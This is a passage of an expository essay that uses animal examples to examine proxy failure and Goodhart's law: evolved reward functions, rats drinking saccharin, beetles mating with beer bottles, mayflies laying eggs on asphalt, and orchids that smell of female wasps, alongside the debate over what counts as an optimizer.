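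That is enough to move the cell towards the source. Suppose it swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when the concentration is rising and 1 second when it is falling. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres towards the source and 20 away from it, so it gains 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds without choosing either direction.

The bacterium only just meets the working definition of optimizing a proxy. The alternatives are directions of travel, which it tries one after another, and the score is the change in concentration. Following this signal does not always lead to food. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemical relatives of sugars and amino acids that it cannot use as food.

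Odours in moving air seldom form a smooth gradient. Turbulence breaks them into filaments separated by clean air, so the concentration at any point fluctuates. Male moths tracking a female's scent fly upwind when they meet a filament and sweep from side to side when they lose it. A moth can reach the source this way without ever comparing two concentrations, because it takes its direction from the wind. It is hard to say what such a moth ranks, and its steering looks more like control than selection among candidates.

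A petrel following dimethyl sulfide might resemble the bacterium or the moth. If it resembles the moth, it could arrive at a patch of plastic without ranking patches by smell. In either case, a fixed steering rule would stay the same whatever the bird found, whereas an animal that learns can change which smells it follows.

### Rewards chosen for their effect on fitness

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, which is a number it receives as it goes along. Diagrams usually show the reward arriving from the outside world. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that an animal's rewards always arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. Something must therefore have settled which events count as rewarding, and they propose a two-stage account in which evolution did so:

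$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $r$ is a reward function from a set $R$ of possible ones, and $E$ is an environment drawn from the range $\mathcal{E}$ that the animal's species might encounter. The history $h$ is everything that happens as an animal with reward function $r$ learns to live in $E$, and $F$ scores that history for fitness. Evolution selects reward functions by fitness, but the animal never has access to $F$ and chooses its actions by reward. Its reward system therefore looks like the counterpart of a reward model.

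The equation has the same nested form as the pair from Hubinger and colleagues, but its inner process is learning. The reward function can therefore capture what holds everywhere, such as the need for water, while the animal learns where the water is in its own environment.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world of 36 squares. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from one life to the next. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for a single time step, and each such step added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. A computer tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lives of 75,000 steps, and this one produced the highest fitness:

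| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The first row matters most because the agent is nearly always hungry. In that row, the agent gets 0.04 less reward when it is thirsty than when it is not, although thirst does not count toward fitness. Many reward functions outperformed the best one based on hunger alone, and all of them penalized thirst in this way. The size of the penalty also mattered. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but it then ate too seldom and ended with lower fitness. Those agents optimized a proxy at the expense of the goal, so the outer search rejected their reward functions.

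In a second experiment, the agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at the very next step. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box than for a shut one. Agents with this reward function opened empty boxes for the first half of their lives and began to eat steadily as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best hunger-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

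These results add to Hubinger and colleagues' explanation for inherited proxies. Even when an agent can sense the events that raise its fitness, as these agents could, it may do better with rewards for the steps that lead to those events. The experiments are less informative about how such rewards fail, because the search tested reward functions in the same range of worlds it was choosing them for. No agent encountered something new, like plastic, that triggered its rewards without raising its fitness.

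An earlier simulation used evolution for the search. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each simulated creature two small neural networks. The evaluation network converted what the creature sensed into one number for how good its situation was. The creature inherited this network and kept it unchanged for life. The action network chose the creature's moves. The creature also inherited this network's starting weights, but adjusted them during its life, strengthening moves that raised the evaluation. The creatures had to find plants to eat and avoid predators, and could shelter in trees.

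Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original report omitted many settings and had no statistical tests. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps each time, and recorded how long the population took to die out.

| Population | Mean survival in steps |
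|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, with neither | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning clearly helped, but adding inheritance to learning gained only about 60 steps. The creatures in the learning-only populations did well even though they inherited nothing, so selection had not improved the evaluations they learned from. Some of the benefit of learning must therefore have come from something other than well-evolved goals. Runs of 2,000 steps may also be too short for selection to do much, which would help explain why evolution alone did worse than random movement. The simulation shows that the two-stage arrangement can work, but it is weak evidence that evolution reliably finds good rewards.

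### Learning to prefer sweetness without energy

A small example shows how a sound learning rule can lead an animal away from food. Suppose an animal stores a value $V$ for each food, which is the reward it expects from eating it. After each taste, it moves the value halfway towards the reward $r$ it has just experienced:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.5\,(r - V).$$

Suppose also that reward depends only on sweetness, that a calorie-free sweetener gives 10 and fruit gives 6, and that both values start at zero.

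| Tastes of each | Value of sweetener | Value of fruit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5.25 | 3.50 |

The animal now prefers the food that gives it no energy. The learning works properly, and in a world without sweetener it would have led the animal to the ripest fruit. Here, more learning strengthens the wrong preference, because the values approach 10 and 6 and the difference approaches 4. If the animal still samples the lower-valued food, but less often as the difference grows, it will eat less and less fruit. A single process is increasing the proxy while the animal does worse on the goal, which was not the case in Garrabrant's sugar example.

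In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby similarly reported that hungry rats would learn to run to a saccharin solution, although saccharin provides no energy. They concluded that the sweet taste was rewarding in itself. If the rats had found it rewarding only because they had earlier learned to associate sweetness with food, the reward should have faded once the food stopped coming, but the rats kept working for saccharin.

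Gilbert (1972), in *Persistence of palatability-induced polydipsia*, looked for such fading over a longer period. Six rats had only a saccharin solution to drink and six had only sugar water, for 18 days with unlimited food and 38 days on restricted rations. When food was short, the saccharin group drank 3.7 times as much solution as it drank plain water in comparable periods. Many rats drank most on the first day, but neither group showed a clear decline after that. Gilbert noted that two of the main ingredients of the rats' dry food contained some sugar, so sweetness may not have completely lost its connection with energy. The rats also had no second drink to choose, so the experiment shows that the attraction lasts, but not that rats would choose saccharin over real food.

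Elliot Valenstein had offered rats that choice in 1967, in an experiment that Gilbert describes. Well-fed rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin, but during 30 days of restricted food, when they most needed the glucose, rats preferred the saccharin. Valenstein later cautioned that this does not always happen, but said that when it does, the rats may starve unnecessarily. Gilbert suggests that hunger makes rats react more strongly to taste.

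But taste is only part of a rat's reward. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution and then put liquid food directly into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer the flavour paired with the food, so something beyond the mouth must have contributed to the reward. In the worked example, suppose the energy in fruit adds 5 to its reward, raising it to 11. After three tastes its value is 9.625, and the animal prefers fruit. Any addition greater than 4 would reverse the preference, so whether the animal makes the mistake depends on how much reward it gets from energy as well as from sweetness.

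Sweetness is also a cue that helps the body prepare for calories. Swithers and Davidson gave some rats food in which sweetness reliably came with more calories, and gave others food sweetened with saccharin, which broke that connection. The rats given saccharin ate more and gained more weight. The sweetener therefore not only attracted the animals but also made sweetness less useful for regulating how much they ate.

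### A reward signal without food or taste

James Olds and Peter Milner removed the taste as well. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Olds was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. He repeated the current only there, and then he and Milner tested whether rats would work for it.

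Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats would step on a pedal to receive electrical stimulation of the brain. In one test box, the pedal was placed where a rat would step on it about 25 times in the first hour just by looking out of the only opening. With no current, the rate then fell to five times an hour or fewer. When the pedal delivered rewarding stimulation, the rate rose to 200 or more times an hour, though the rats received no other reward.

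Electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain can strengthen an action without food, drink or taste. This is the most direct evidence that the signal is real and not just a number researchers infer from choices. The experiment doesn't show what the rat feels, or that ordinary feeding relies on exactly the same signal.

John and colleagues extend the argument to dopamine, a chemical messenger that many addictive drugs affect. They call it one of the brain's proxies for value and connect it more with wanting something than with liking it, although it is often described as a pleasure chemical. Bursts of dopamine follow unexpected rewards and other notable events, and strengthen connections between the nerve cells involved in what led up to those events. Over time, the strength of these connections reflects how valuable an action or object has been on average.

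In their terms, the regulator is a circuit linking the basal ganglia, thalamus and prefrontal cortex, and its goal is the organism's fitness, utility or wellbeing. The agents are neural representations of actions and objects, which compete for limited attention, time and energy. A representation of eating might prevail over one of sleeping because its connections are stronger. A drug that raises dopamine directly strengthens the representations of taking the drug, whether or not it benefits the person. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and other activities lose value by comparison.

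John and colleagues say that the evidence here was already well established and that their contribution is to describe it as proxy failure. That description changes the optimizer to one system in the brain. The whole person may oppose that system, since John and colleagues list conscious self-control among the main things that keep addiction in check. Someone who craves a cigarette but throws the packet away has acted against one ranking and in line with another. "The animal" can therefore hide more than one process, much as "humans" did in the sentences about sugar.

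### Whether the animal has missed its goal

A rat working for saccharin gets the taste it is working for. If reward is the rat's goal, the rat has succeeded, and there is no failure for Goodhart's law to explain. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy similarly argued that addicts' behaviour reflects their preferences. John and colleagues reply that this rules out proxy failure by assumption.

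In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) agrees that reward must guide behaviour, because natural selection is too slow to do so within a life. Selection shaped the reward system, but he thinks the connection between reward and reproduction is now only historical. He would therefore identify an addiction by the addict's temporary preference for the drug, rather than by the drug's effect on fitness or how rewarding it is at the moment.

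Temporary preferences arise partly because people and other animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose a reward of size $A$ after $D$ days is worth $A/(1+D)$ now, and a person can have a reward of 4 on day 10 or 8 on day 13. On day 0 these are worth about 0.36 and 0.57, so the person plans to wait. On day 10 they are worth 4 and 2, so the person takes the smaller reward. For Ainslie, a goal is an aim that survives such reversals, so the larger reward is the goal and the smaller one is a hijacker.

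This works well for a smoker who wants to quit, but less well for a rat that always prefers saccharin to glucose, because saccharin would then be the rat's goal. We can call the rat's choice a failure only by appealing to fitness, health or the experimenter's view of what is good for rats.

Aspartame raises the same difficulty in the opposite case, because the dieter is glad that it tastes sweet while supplying few calories. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation*, in which a process at one level uses a proxy failure at another. The dieter and the rat may both choose the sweeter drink, but the dieter also applies a second standard, which favours fewer calories. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell that the dieter's was planned and the rat's was, by the standard of nutrition, a mistake.

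### Habits and fixed responses

A common objection is that much animal behaviour is habitual or inborn, so the animal isn't optimizing anything when it responds. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test that can, in some cases, distinguish habitual responses from those aimed at an outcome. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made one kind repellent by following it with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets.

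Rats that now disliked the lever's pellets pressed less than rats that now disliked the free ones. The first group could not have learned to press less from an unpleasant taste after pressing, because pressing produced no pellets during the test. They must have combined their knowledge of which pellet the lever had produced with their knowledge that this pellet was now bad, so their pressing depended on how much they currently valued the pellet it had produced.

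The animal in the worked example would fail this test. Suppose it has stored 8.75 for the sweetener and then learns somewhere else that the sweetener makes it ill. The update rule changes $V$ only after a taste at the usual place, so the animal goes back and tastes it again. If the reward for that taste is −10, the stored value falls to −0.625 and the animal then switches to fruit. Real rats can behave this way too. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the pellets lost their appeal, whereas rats that had made 500 kept pressing.

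The difference bears on a dispute about whether learning resembles natural selection. John and colleagues borrow the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea of "selection by consequences", that reinforcement preserves actions that turned out well just as natural selection preserves traits. In a commentary on their article, Jonathan Bartlett objects that an agent with a result in mind can choose an action before it has brought any benefit, while natural selection can favour only what is already useful. The lightly trained rats fit Bartlett's description, and the heavily trained ones fit Skinner's.

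A defender of the view can easily accept that some behaviour is habitual. The heavily trained rat no longer weighs results when it presses the lever, but its habit came from earlier learning that favoured whatever brought more reward. The optimizing happened during the rat's life, before it pressed the lever.

The view fits inborn responses less well. A greylag goose rolling a stray egg back to its nest will often finish the movement even if the egg slips away. The view also fails for the snakes that encountered cane toads in Australia, at least in their choice of prey, since Phillips and Shine could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic food. In such cases, the animal can at most adjust how it carries out the response, and selection has to correct the response itself. The view is therefore strong for rats' responses to sweet tastes and weak for snakes' responses to toads, and a single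 species may have responses of both kinds.

A petrel might follow dimethyl sulfide because it has learned that the smell leads to krill, or because it has an inborn rule to steer toward the smell. If it learned the link, it should lose interest once the smell regularly leads to plastic instead of food, unless swallowing plastic is itself rewarding. A petrel with the inborn rule would keep following the smell however often it went hungry. Counts of plastic in dead birds' stomachs cannot distinguish the two, because both kinds of petrel could have swallowed the same amount.

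## The view that nothing optimizes the proxy

A petrel that steers towards dimethyl sulfide by an inborn rule may not be optimizing anything. On this view, the bird's response stayed the same while people added plastic to the sea. No process ranks alternatives by their smell, so optimization did not make the smell a less reliable sign of food.

### Organisms as adaptation-executers

The view's slogan, that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers, comes from a 1992 chapter by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), by the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares an adaptation to a Phillips screwdriver. The purpose of turning cross-head screws existed only in the designer's mind, so the screwdriver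 does not change shape when someone tries it on a flat-head screw. Similarly, nothing in a taste bud records why a taste for sugar spread, and taste buds respond to ice cream just as they did to sugar when it was scarce for our ancestors.

One reader objected that the slogan is like saying that the chess computer Deep Blue executes instructions and therefore does not look for good positions. Deep Blue does both, because its instructions make it compare positions. The objection is sound, because some adaptations are fixed reactions but others are machinery for comparing options. Yudkowsky describes the taste bud as a sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, and then describes a person who wants chocolate, plans to get some and eats it. That person is executing an adaptation and also choosing by taste. The slogan can therefore be true even if organisms optimize a proxy, as long as they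 do not optimize fitness. To show that nothing optimizes the proxy, a defender of the view needs cases in which the adaptation does not compare options.

### What counts as an evolutionary trap

Biologists have collected many candidates. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) introduced the term *evolutionary trap* for cases where a once useful response to a cue has become harmful because the environment changed. An *ecological trap* is the special case in which the animal chooses a bad place to live or breed.

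*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes three ways an ecological trap can arise: a poor habitat can become more attractive, an attractive habitat can become poorer, or both can happen at once. In its example of the second, forest managers spray part of a forest with insecticide. An insect-eating bird that settles wherever the leaves look fresh and green will settle in the sprayed part as readily as in the rest. The leaves look the same as before and the bird responds to them as it always did, but the insects are gone. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates the view very clearly.

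To demonstrate a real trap, Robertson and Hutto require evidence of three things:

- The animals prefer one option to another, or like both equally.
- Survival or reproduction differs between the options.
- The animals do worse with the option that they prefer, or with one that they like as much as a better one.

They call the trap *severe* if the animals prefer the worse option and an *equal-preference* trap if they are indifferent. A high density of animals does not prove preference, because dominant individuals may have driven the others into poor habitat. Of 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or were cited as showing one, only eight had a reasonable measure of preference and only five met all three criteria. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, later searched 594 papers and counted 43 that demonstrated traps, affecting 100 species.

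The petrel example would not pass a test that requires evidence of what a bird prefers when krill and plastic are both available and of how that choice affects its survival or breeding. Savoca and colleagues compared how often different species had swallowed plastic, which shows neither.

Even a trap that meets the criteria might involve optimizing, because the criteria establish that animals make a harmful mistake but not how they come to make it. In a severe trap, the animal prefers the worse option, and it may have formed that preference by comparing the two.

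### Beetles on beer bottles

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that male Australian jewel beetles of the genus *Julodimorpha* try to mate with beer bottles. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large, brown and flightless. The two entomologists noticed males on discarded 375 ml bottles at Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

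Gwynne and Rentz then laid four stubbies on open ground. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their account of the result. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them in all. No male left until the researchers removed it, and one held on while ants bit its genitals. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and light reflected from small bumps on it, which resemble the surface of a female. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*. WGBH's version of the column explains that beer was not the attraction, since the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the spout.

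The behaviour is real, but a two-page paper about a handful of bottles cannot fully explain it. Gwynne and Rentz did not vary colour and bumps separately. Their four-bottle trial also did not measure preference, because the males had no female to choose instead. Robertson and Blumstein write that males mobbed the bottles while ignoring fertile females nearby, and that the trap ended when the manufacturer removed the bumps, but they cite no follow-up study for the second claim. A male on a bottle is wasting his time, but it is unknown whether enough males did this to reduce the population. According to Scientific American, nobody had studied it.

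### Mayflies on dry roads

The evidence on mayflies is much better. Adult mayflies live briefly, and the females lay their eggs on water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics watched six species swarm, mate and lay eggs on an asphalt road beside a mountain creek near Budapest (*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, 1998). One female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die if she lays them on asphalt.

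Kriska and colleagues suspected that the mayflies were responding to polarized light. Light is horizontally polarized when its waves vibrate mainly from side to side, as they do after reflecting off a smooth, level surface such as water. The researchers laid one-metre by two-metre sheets of different materials on the road and randomly varied their order. They counted how many mayflies landed on a patch ten centimetres square in 30 seconds. The figures below are total landings for one species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, over 24 counts on the evening of 11 May 1997.

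| Surface | Degree of polarization | Landings |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | 2 |

The plastic and the black cloth reflected about the same amount of light, and the sheets did not differ in temperature, so neither darkness nor warmth can explain the result. Intermediate polarization had an intermediate effect. On another evening, a slightly shiny black cloth with 15% polarization received 38 landings, while the plastic received 217. The swarm followed the plastic when the researchers slowly carried it flat along the road, but ignored it when they held it upright, so that its reflection was no longer horizontally polarized.

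Other water insects often leave an unsuitable surface soon after landing, once they can sense more than its reflection, but these mayflies stayed. Kriska and colleagues suggest that the visual cue was strong enough to override the other senses.

Dry asphalt polarized light evenly, by about 31%. The creek polarized light in patches, because ripples change the angle of the surface and light coming up from below the water weakens the polarization. Kriska and colleagues inferred that a road can attract mayflies more strongly than the creek they came from. Robertson and Hutto rate the study among the strongest in their review, and it was one of only two that assigned treatments at random. The experiment directly tested the preference for black plastic over cloth, but none of the test sheets was water. The preference for asphalt over the creek is therefore inferred from the polarization measurements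 and from mayflies' habit of laying eggs on the road.

### Responses that keep rising beyond their natural range

Kriska and colleagues call the road's reflection a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial cue that produces a stronger response than the natural one it resembles. Gwynne and Rentz proposed the same explanation for the bottles. A simple model shows how a beetle can respond most strongly to something that none of its ancestors ever met, even though no process searched for a stronger cue.

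Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, represent a stimulus by how strongly it activates each of an animal's receptors, on a scale from zero to one. The *overlap* of two stimuli $a$ and $b$ is

$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i .$$

Suppose that evolution or learning has attached a strong response to one stimulus, $s^+$, and a weak response to another, $s^-$. The model then ranks any new stimulus $s$ by

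$$d(s) = s \cdot s^+ - s \cdot s^- .$$

In an invented example, a male beetle has one receptor for brownness and one for shine. Bare ground activates them at (0.2, 0.1) and a female at (0.6, 0.4). Subtracting the ground's activations from the female's gives weights of 0.4 for brownness and 0.3 for shine. The weighted sum is 0.11 for the ground and 0.36 for the female, which is enough to tell them apart. A bottle that activates the receptors at (1.0, 0.7) scores 0.61, higher than the female.

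The bottle lies on the straight line that runs from the ground through the female, at twice the female's distance from the ground. If $x$ is the position on this line, with the ground at 0 and the female at 1, then

$$d(x) = \lVert s^+ - s^- \rVert^2\, x + \text{constant} = 0.25x + 0.11 .$$

The score keeps rising past the female's value of $x = 1$. Before there were bottles, a male whose response levelled off beyond $x = 1$ would have fathered as many young as one whose response kept rising, because neither ever met anything above that value. The red doors example has the same problem, with a colour instead of a curve. The brewery made a bottle at $x = 2$, but not to attract beetles.

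Experiments with other animals show the same pattern. Niko Tinbergen reported in 1942 that male grayling butterflies chased dummy females more often the darker the dummies were. Herring gulls offered two grey dummy eggs consistently preferred the lighter one, though they did not reliably prefer pure white. In a 1975 experiment, rats were rewarded for responding to noise at one of two volumes, 78 or 87 decibels, and not at the other. Their responses increased with volume if the louder noise was rewarded and decreased with volume if the quieter one was.

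The pattern does not hold for every kind of change. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed evidence from insects to humans and found that responses often keep rising as a stimulus becomes more intense, but usually peak near the familiar stimulus when a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation. A different hue is more like a rearrangement, which might be why the beetles ignored the wine bottles, but nobody has tested the beetles on a graded series. The mayflies fit the model better, since their landings rose with polarization up to a plastic sheet that polarized light more strongly than the road did.

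*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that shaped a response and the conditions in which an animal or a model uses it. Defenders of this view classify both cases as distribution shift because Goodhart's law, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, requires optimization to cause the collapse of the relationship between the proxy and the goal. In these cases, a brewery and a road crew caused it.

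### Searching and steering

Whether the animals optimize anything depends partly on how "optimize" is defined. Under Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer because it does no searching. Its designer did the search by considering possible tools for the job.

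By this definition, whether a system is optimizing depends on what happens inside it, so behaviour alone cannot establish it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an observer can attribute an objective to anything, even a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They think that most organisms, such as plants, only carry out rules that evolution selected in advance. A beetle would count as an optimizer only if its nervous system compared candidate mates, and a mayfly only if its nervous system compared places to lay its eggs.

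Abram Demski responded to this definition in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He divides what people call optimization into two clusters. A *selection* process tries options one after another, gets feedback on how good each is, and finally outputs the best. Only that final output matters. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and never tries the alternatives. It uses its sensors to correct its course, and each correction affects what it can do next. A thermostat is a simple controller and a plant is a very complicated one. A chess program is a controller during the game, because it can make each move only once, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many possible moves first.

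Demski thinks that Hubinger and colleagues left out too much by counting only selection as optimization, because a controller can bring about difficult results in a complicated world without searching for anything. One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that selectors should behave more coherently than controllers in unfamiliar conditions, since a selector will still find something that scores well, whereas a controller may stop working. He had little confidence in this argument, and the mayflies are evidence against it. If they are controllers, they still behaved coherently when they followed a moving sheet of plastic down a road, a situation that no mayfly had evolved to handle.

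Demski gives natural selection as an example of selection, but a commenter doubted that it fits. The commenter checked it against four features in Demski's description:

| Feature of a selection process | Natural selection, according to the commenter |
|---|---|
| It can try any option directly | No, only small changes to existing organisms |
| It gets direct feedback on each option | Yes |
| Earlier choices do not affect how good an option is | No, earlier organisms make up much of the environment |
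| Only the final output matters | No, the current organisms matter throughout |

Demski had already conceded part of this, writing that evolution looks more like a process that has to perform well as it goes along. He also suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. Neither point supports the idea that natural selection optimized the smell, because Price's equation still measures fitness by number of offspring, whether evolution is classed as selection or control.

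Drawing on this distinction, Demski suggested in a later exchange with Manheim that Goodhart's law should apply only to selection, except perhaps for the causal variant. A selection process scores its options, and we can compare that score with what we think the process is for. A pure controller contains no such score. Observers attribute a goal to it based on how it steers, so there is no separate proxy to compare with the goal. Demski argued that a controller with an explicit objective would probably be using it to plan, which is itself selection.

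On this view, Goodhart's law would not apply to the beetle or the mayfly if they act only as controllers. But Demski called the idea vague and soon partly withdrew it, saying that the law's four variants might apply to controllers in a more complicated way.

Manheim thought they do apply, though unequally. In his rocket example, the main dangers are regressional and extremal while engineers are still comparing designs and routes. A search for the route that uses the least fuel might pick a swing around the sun that would kill the crew. Once the rocket is flying, nobody can reset it and try again, so causal failures matter more. An action may change the situation irreversibly and leave the controller relying on a model that no longer applies. Manheim agreed that his analysis was tentative. It also fits the mayfly awkwardly, because the mayfly's old rule stopped working when people built a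 road, not because of anything the mayfly did.

### Whether the error grows with search

The dispute over definitions matters less if we can find out what makes the error worse. One test is to hold the environment fixed and increase the search applied to the proxy, by letting the animal compare more options or learn for longer. If the error grows, something is optimizing the proxy. The view that nothing optimizes it is correct if the error stays the same with more search and grows only when the environment changes.

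Garrabrant's sampler, which did worse with more draws, shows the first pattern. The animal whose learned preference for sweetener strengthened with every taste shows it too, as do the overoptimization curves for reward models.

A hypothetical example shows how the two patterns can combine. Suppose every stretch of road polarizes light more strongly than any stretch of water, and a tenth of the suitable-looking surfaces in a valley are road. One kind of mayfly lays its eggs on the first surface that looks wet enough. Another kind inspects several randomly chosen surfaces and lays its eggs on the one that polarizes light most strongly.

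| Rule for choosing a surface | Eggs lost with no road | Eggs lost when a tenth is road |
|---|---|---|
| First acceptable surface | 0% | 10% |
| Best of 5 | 0% | 41% |
| Best of 20 | 0% | 88% |

The mayfly that takes the first acceptable surface fits the view that nothing optimizes the proxy. It loses a tenth of its eggs however many surfaces the valley offers, and would lose more only if there were more road. For the choosier mayfly, the road makes the error possible, and comparing more surfaces makes it more likely. Comparing twenty surfaces does no harm if there is no road. Distribution shift and Goodhart's law are therefore not always rival explanations, and both are needed to explain the last row.

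The beetle looks like the first kind of mayfly. A male that mounts the first suitable object and stays there makes no further comparisons. He is searching in the everyday sense, but a longer flight takes him past more females as well as more bottles, and his chance of choosing wrongly depends on the ratio of bottles to females. If bottles look better than females from a distance, he is more likely to choose wrongly, but that likelihood doesn't grow as he searches longer. This conclusion would change if Robertson and Blumstein are right that males passed over nearby females. Such males might be comparing objects, and a male with more objects in view would then be more likely to end up on a bottle.

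Real mayflies are harder to classify. They do not seem to accept just any surface that is polarized enough. A few square metres of black plastic attracted all the mayflies swarming over the road for tens of metres around, although they had accepted the asphalt until then. When Kriska and colleagues netted some of them and released them on other test surfaces, they flew back to the plastic, which suggests that they rank surfaces. But the researchers also saw females turn back on reaching the edge of a dark patch of road. A rule such as "turn back when the polarization drops" would gather mayflies over the most polarized surface without any mayfly comparing two places, much as *E. coli* gathers near food. Following such a rule might narrowly count as optimizing under the working definition, but it would not under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The test is inconclusive too, because it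 is unclear whether a mayfly that steers for longer is searching more. If longer steering does lead more females to the road, the warmth of the asphalt makes matters worse, because it prolongs the swarming there by about 15 minutes.

More natural selection should have the opposite effect and reduce the error, as it seems to have done for the snakes that met cane toads. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, modelled populations caught in traps and found that rapid evolution may save many of them from extinction. Learning can also help, though not at first. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes how animals often respond to a new situation in whatever way used to work. Learning is therefore less useful to an adult mayfly, which has little time to try again.

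Conservationists can also remove a trap by changing the surroundings. Water insects lay eggs on solar panels, and Robertson and Blumstein cite work in which a grid of white lines on the panels eliminated the attraction. Such successes don't show that the environment was the whole cause, because removing the road from the invented valley would save the eggs of the choosy mayflies as well as the others. To test whether choosiness also contributes, an experimenter would have to leave the road in place and vary how many surfaces each female could inspect before she laid.

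## The view that another party optimizes the cue

Some misleading cues exist only because earlier versions of them worked, unlike asphalt, which road builders do not choose for its effect on mayflies. If an orchid sets more seed when wasps mistake its flowers for mates, selection on orchids favours whatever keeps wasps making the mistake. On this view, selection on orchids optimizes against the cue that wasps use to recognize mates, so the optimization acts on a different lineage from the one that suffers. Although orchids know nothing about wasps, the result resembles the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

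### Orchids that smell of female wasps

The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* gives its visitors no food. Males of the wasp *Neozeleboria cryptoides* pollinate it while trying to mate with the flowers, which attract them from a distance by scent. *On the success of a swindle* (Schiestl, 2005) describes how researchers separated the scents of flowers and female wasps into their components and recorded how a male's antenna responded to each. The antenna responded to one compound, found in both scents, and that compound attracted males in the field. The flower's lip also resembles a female's body.

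Selection favors orchids that leave more offspring, as it does with petrels. But an orchid's offspring depend on how many males it attracts, so a scent that attracts more males tends to spread. Schiestl (2004), in *Floral evolution and pollinator mate choice in a sexually deceptive orchid*, tested what males prefer by offering them dummy females. When the dummies were the same size, males preferred the one with more pheromone. When the pheromone was equal, they tried to mate with medium-sized dummies more often than with small ones. The flowers' lips are longer and broader than a real female's body, and the flowers produce on average ten times as much pheromone. Schiestl thinks the males' preferences probably explain these differences. The experiment did not count seeds, so the link between a stronger scent and more offspring is inferred.

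A brewery would have made the same beer bottles if beetles had ignored them, but the orchids would probably have evolved differently if wasps had ignored strongly scented flowers.

Selection favors orchids that attract more males, and the most attractive scent can differ from that of the local females. According to Science News' *Better than a local lady*, Nicolas Vereecken and Florian Schiestl studied 15 populations and found that male bees preferred both the scent of females from elsewhere and the scent of *Ophrys exaltata*, a European orchid, to that of local females. A perfect copy of the local females' scent would therefore probably have attracted fewer bees. Susan Milius reported for the same magazine that, in tests with a related orchid that attracts wasps, dead females carrying the flower's scent drew more than twice as many mating attempts as dead females carrying a real female's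 scent.

*How an orchid harms its pollinator* (Wong and Schiestl, 2002) reports field experiments on what the Australian wasps lose. Males could not tell the orchid's scent from a female's, but they learned to avoid places where orchids grew. This saved them wasted visits but left the females there worse off. A female among orchids attracted fewer males than a female on her own, and none of the males she attracted tried to mate with her. Large patches of orchids reduced the number of approaches more than small ones did.

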